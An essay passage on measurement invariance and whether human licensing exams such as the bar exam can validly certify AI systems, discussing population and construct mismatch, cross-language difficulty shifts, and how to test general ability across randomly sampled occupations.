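These comparisons depend on what testing specialists call measurement invariance, which holds when a given score means the same thing for every group of test-takers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare giving AI a human test without checking for invariance to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

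They use a definition from 1993. Let X be the answers to a test, ξ the ability or trait behind them and g the group that a test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if, for every level y of the ability:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, two test-takers with the same ability have the same chances of each result, whichever group they come from.

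A simple model of a score shows what goes wrong otherwise:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here α is the score of a test-taker with average ability, λ is how much the score rises with ability, and ε is noise. Suppose ability is measured in standard deviations from the average law graduate, and that α is 60 and λ is 10 for graduates. Suppose that for AI systems α is 85 and λ is 5, because they know the rules well regardless of their ability to handle a case. Ignoring noise, a score of 80 then indicates a graduate two standard deviations above the average (60 + 10 × 2 = 80) but an AI system one standard deviation below it (85 − 5 × 1 = 80).

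Sühr and colleagues call this a population mismatch, in which the values of α and λ found for people don't hold for models. They also describe a construct mismatch, in which the trait doesn't exist in the same form in models, so there is no common ξ to measure.

Researchers can test for invariance by estimating α and λ separately in each group and comparing them. Models have mostly failed this check on personality tests. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that the models of the time didn't necessarily have a human personality, or that the tests didn't measure it in them. Similar average scores for models and humans prove little, because human averages on a five-point scale fall near the middle, and so does the average of a model that gives the same answer to every question, since the tests score some questions in reverse.

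*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined how translating benchmarks changes the difficulty of individual questions for models. On average, 31.8% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and professional subjects, were significantly harder or easier for the models in other languages than in English. For MGSM, a set of maths problems, the figure was 48.3%. The chance of a right answer shifted by about 22 percentage points on average. Since difficulty can change this much when the same kind of test-taker switches language, we can't assume that a question is equally hard for a person and a machine.

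*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a comparison with people in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of the 1,031 questions in a Brazilian national test. Panels base pass marks on what a barely competent human candidate would get right, so a system that finds different questions hard can reach the mark without resembling that candidate.

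The evidence from personality tests applies only partly to licensing exams, because exam questions have correct answers. A model can be right about when a contract becomes binding, whereas "I feel comfortable around people" has no correct answer and gets its whole meaning from its connection with a trait. For exams, invariance becomes important when someone uses the answers to infer how well the test-taker would do the job.

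Sühr and colleagues warn that people will make that move too easily. They call the danger false certification, and mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The lawyers trusted AI too much, but the episode doesn't show that exam scores were the reason.

A full test of invariance on a bar exam would also need a population of AI systems, and nobody knows how to define one. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. Researchers also haven't settled whether a single model is like one person or a population, since it can answer as many characters.

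Sühr and colleagues discuss the rival view that benchmarks are valuable because they rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image tests, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their order stayed the same. Ranking is enough for choosing between two systems, but a licence depends on reaching a certain level. A test that ranks reliably therefore can't replace a licensing exam if its scores are unstable.

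### Whether the difficulty is the same for people and AI

Other writers think that testing people and testing AI are the same problem. Pesce (2026) takes this furthest in a short blog essay, *Quacks, Ergo Duck*. He argues that people have had trouble measuring human intelligence for 150 years because it doesn't break down into measurable parts and is too general for any one test. AI testing now has the same trouble, so he concludes that testers must be trying to measure the same thing and that general AI has already arrived.

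The conclusion doesn't follow, because two things can be hard to measure for similar reasons without being the same thing. The weather and the stock market, for example, are both hard to forecast because each has many interacting parts. AI is also hard to test for reasons that apply much less to humans, such as models having been trained on the test questions.

Pesce is right, though, that human tests have the same kind of gaps. NCBE, for example, could check its new questions only for differences between men and women, so measurement invariance is partly assumed even among the people for whom the bar exam was written.

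A more careful case for treating people and machines alike began with the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) describes "universal psychometrics", a single framework that he and others developed from 2012 for measuring the cognitive abilities of people, animals and machines. *Position* (2023) proposes using the statistical methods behind human exams to choose questions for AI systems and estimate their ability.

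Researchers can apply the methods of human testing to AI systems without giving them exams written for people. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends applying the principles of human testing to new tests, because an ability may not relate to its outward signs in AI systems as it does in people. Sühr and colleagues want much the same, so the two sides differ less on this point than their titles suggest.

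Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against two errors that critics of AI make in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. One is to overlook outside factors that keep a model from showing an ability it has, as the letter-only format did in the asthma case. The other is to dismiss an ability because the model performs the task differently from a person.

Their warning limits what anyone can conclude from the differences between people and AI. If a system never went to law school and learned the rules in an odd order, its exam score is weaker evidence of competence than a graduate's. The system may still be good at the work. A tester can find out by testing the work directly, and a system that does well on a fair sample of real cases doesn't also have to learn or reason like a lawyer.

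### A minimum in one profession and ability in general

When a state licenses an engineer, it asks whether she has reached a set level in one line of work. A company's claim that its system has general ability is about how well the system does across all kinds of work, including kinds nobody has thought of. A licensing exam has a limited subject, a survey to weight its parts and a pass mark, and none of these exists for general ability.

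Competence is easier to test when a licence covers a narrower range of work. Kane says that testing people directly on the work best suits occupations with a limited scope, such as operating a particular kind of equipment, because an examiner can watch a candidate do a representative share of the work. Law is much harder to test this way. An AI system that only checks leases for missing clauses is therefore easier to certify than a new lawyer, and a system that its maker offers for any purpose is much harder to certify than either.

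Minimum competence is enough for a lawyer partly because she can read up on a new statute or refer the client to a colleague, and boards assume that someone who has finished law school can learn. For a system that is claimed to be general, the ability to learn an unfamiliar task is most of what is in question, so a test would have to measure that ability. Chollet's case for testing the acquisition of new skills is therefore stronger for such a test than for a bar exam.

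Passing several exams does not establish general ability either. A system that passes in law, medicine and accountancy has met the minimum standard in three fields, which testers chose because exams with answer keys already existed. Raji and colleagues would see these as three more specific tests in a collection that still does not cover everything.

Choosing fields at random would support a much stronger claim. Suppose a researcher drew 40 occupations at random from an official list and tested a system on a fair sample of the work in each. If the system met the standard for new entrants in all 40, she could say with 95% confidence that it would do so in at least about 93% of the listed occupations, because 0.93 to the 40th power is about 0.05. This would be a finite test of a very broad ability. But the result would cover only the listed occupations as people do them today, and she would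 first have to write a standard for each of the 40, since most jobs have no licensing exam that sets one.
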